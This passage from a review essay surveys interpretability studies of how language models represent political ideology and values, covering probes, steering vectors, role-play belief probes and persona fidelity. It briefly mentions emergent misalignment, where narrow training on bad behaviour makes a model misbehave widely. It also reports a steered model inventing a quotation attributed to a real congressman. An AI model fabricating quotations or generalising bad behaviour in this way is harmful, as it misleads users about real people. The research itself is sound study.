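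Looking at which words each direction makes more likely avoids this problem. For achievement, the prompted direction favoured "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the unprompted one favoured more general words such as "work", "project" and "development". On a scale where higher numbers mean a broader vocabulary, unprompted directions scored 0.313 and prompted ones 0.141. Prompts that described a person's behaviour without naming the value scored only 0.159, so the narrowing isn't only due to the model repeating words from the prompt. If prompts that name a group have a similar effect, this could help explain why models given those prompts often put all of a group's answers on one option.

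### Playing a part

Role-play raises a similar question about beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters such as Aristotle, who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and used probes to check whether the models' internal representation of what is true changed as well. Prompts, examples and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on that representation. Training a model to have a particular character changed it more. The largest change came with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely.

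Values are harder to test this way because researchers have no labels for what a model itself values, as they do for whether a statement is true or false. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model prompted to express a value has adopted it in any lasting sense.

A persona can also seem to guide a model that would have acted the same way without it. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters from 40 books and scripts. At 3,846 decision points, it compared each character's action with what the model did without the persona. In about three-quarters of these choices, the model's action without the persona already fit the persona. Where the two actions differed, the model was more cautious without the persona. Fidelity to a persona is therefore informative mainly in the remaining quarter of choices.

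### A left-right axis

Most of the internal evidence on how models represent the perspectives of named people and groups comes from American politics. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three seven-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between tokens, just before each statement began. They then trained linear probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score from this activity. The score is based on voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

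On politicians left out of the training, the best head in each model reached a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86, compared with about 0.15 when the scores were shuffled. More flexible probes did no better overall, which supports the idea that the models represent this axis as a direction.

Much of that correlation could come from knowing each politician's party. If the parties were equal in size and their members' scores didn't overlap, a probe that got every party right but ordered the members within each party at random would still reach a correlation of 0.75. An overall correlation of 0.85 would then mean a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. Reporting the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans would show how well the models represent differences within each party.

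More impressively, the same probes predicted the political slant of 400 American news outlets, without retraining, while the models wrote as those outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by balanced panels of analysts. Outlets don't vote in Congress, so memorised voting scores can't explain this. The models must represent something that liberal politicians and liberal outlets have in common, even if it is only that people describe both as liberal.

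Kim, Evans and Schein also used the probes' directions to steer the models' writing on nine issues. Steering strength correlated with how conservative the text sounded, at 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Directions computed from differences between average activations might have worked better, since they outperformed probes when Han and colleagues compared the two methods.

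*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a Brown University thesis, tests how much of the signal comes from recognising the politician. Three models only had to reverse the letters of each politician's name. Their best heads still predicted the politicians' scores with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 when the models wrote statements. Much of what the probes detect is therefore information about the politician that is present whether or not the model is adopting that politician's perspective.

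Nourji also trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004. The best heads reached only 0.42 to 0.67, compared with about 0.80 or more for American politicians from the same years, so the age of the data isn't the main reason for the lower scores. The models' training data may have included less English text about the Europeans, or European politics may fit the American axis badly.

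The heads that did well for one parliament also tended to do well for the other. Rankings of all the heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 between the two parliaments, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for comparisons with the name-reversal task. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure. But a head's activity consists of many numbers, so the same head could represent American and European politics along different directions. Applying the probes trained on the Americans to the Europeans, without retraining, would test whether the direction is shared.

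### The partisan direction in tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied 190,491 tweets by members of Congress instead of their votes. When asked outright, Llama 3.1 8B named the author's party correctly 64.4 percent of the time. A probe on the model's 18th layer had an AUC of 0.945, which means it would rate a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time.

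These two figures are on different scales. The probe's scores for the parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart, which would mean about 83 percent accuracy if both sets of scores followed bell curves. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than it reports. That is plausible, but the probe learned from labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples. Testing the probe on members of Congress whose tweets it had never seen would show whether it had benefited from recognising individual authors.

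The difference between average Republican and Democratic activity had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam suggests that partisanship must therefore occupy several dimensions, but the gap doesn't prove this. In the earlier two-number example, the two kinds of text differ by a single vector, yet if we again assume bell curves, the difference between averages would have an AUC of 0.81 and the best probe 0.94.

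A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activity down into narrower features that are active only a few at a time, provides better evidence for several dimensions. Five of the ten features with the most weight were recognisable themes. One responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights, and another to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and energy. The partisan direction seems to combine many separate talking points.

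Tam also pushed the model in each direction as it completed 150 prompts. When pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance, but when pushed right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and made up a quotation from a Republican congressman. Other published examples are less consistent. When pushed right on repealing Obamacare, the model listed medical organisations that oppose repeal. When Tam removed the direction, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still gave a conservative view of Medicare for All. Scoring all 150 prompts would show how often the pushes work as intended.

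The direction also affected answers that weren't about policy. The model recommended Austin and Portland as places to move to when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right, though its advice about cars and home energy hardly changed. It usually attributed its invented quotations to real people on the matching side. The direction therefore carries information about who belongs to each camp and where they live, as well as what they want. This fits the surface-association hypothesis at least as well as it fits the hypothesis that the direction represents values.

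### One axis or several

A single left-right axis could reflect how American politicians differ more than it reflects a single value space inside the model. In the earlier example of police searches and curfews, one number, *s*, determined a person's support for every policy, even though the policies affected two values. A model could similarly represent many values separately and still place members of Congress along one line, because politicians' priorities tend to vary together. Memorised party positions would also produce a line.

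Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for four axes in eight open models: equality against markets, international against national interests, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. GPT-4o wrote statements for each side, based on 970 news headlines. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85, although the first is usually associated with the left and the second with the right. The similarity had fallen to −0.17 by layer 28.

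Hu and colleagues regard the similarity in early layers as a confusion that later layers resolve. It could also reflect a real connection, since both redistribution and policing require a strong state. On statements from new sources, probes for the four separate axes stayed accurate while a single left-right probe got worse. A single axis therefore leaves out distinctions that these models represent.

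It also describes models' stated positions poorly. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics cancelled out strongly conservative ones on others. The paper reports the same pattern among moderate voters. A probe trained on politicians, whose views are unusually consistent, may therefore make political opinion look simpler than it is.

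Finding several axes doesn't show whether a model has one value space or many value systems, because each system could have several axes of its own. Testing whether an axis found in one setting carries over to another is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. The probes in Kim, Evans and Schein carried over from politicians to news outlets. Nourji reports that Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found a liberal-conservative direction that carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating voting preferences.

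*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested political personas in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a model's answers by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass but usually left the personas in the same order. The study infers that models represent political positions in broadly the same way in every language. However, that order is fairly easy to preserve, because personas such as the libertarian left and the authoritarian right start far apart.

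Groups that break the usual pattern would make a harder test. Hu and colleagues mention France's National Front (now the National Rally), commonly called far right although it has supported left-leaning economic policies. Researchers could learn the economic and social directions from other parties, then use them to read a model's activity while it expresses this party's values. If the model has one value space, those directions should place the party on the left economically and on the right socially. If it has a separate value system for each party, directions learned from the others should work badly. If it relies on surface association with the label "far right", the directions should place the party further right on both axes.

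Most studies of models' internal activity examine small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the activity of the leading commercial ones, and they cover either American politics or Schwartz's theory. The European data and the value experiments in several languages extend this range only a little. The political steering experiments also judge a reply by how partisan it sounds, rather than by whether real Republicans or Democrats would agree with it. Researchers could push a model along its partisan direction while it answers OpinionQA, then check whether its answers, and the correlations between them, move closer to those of the intended party.
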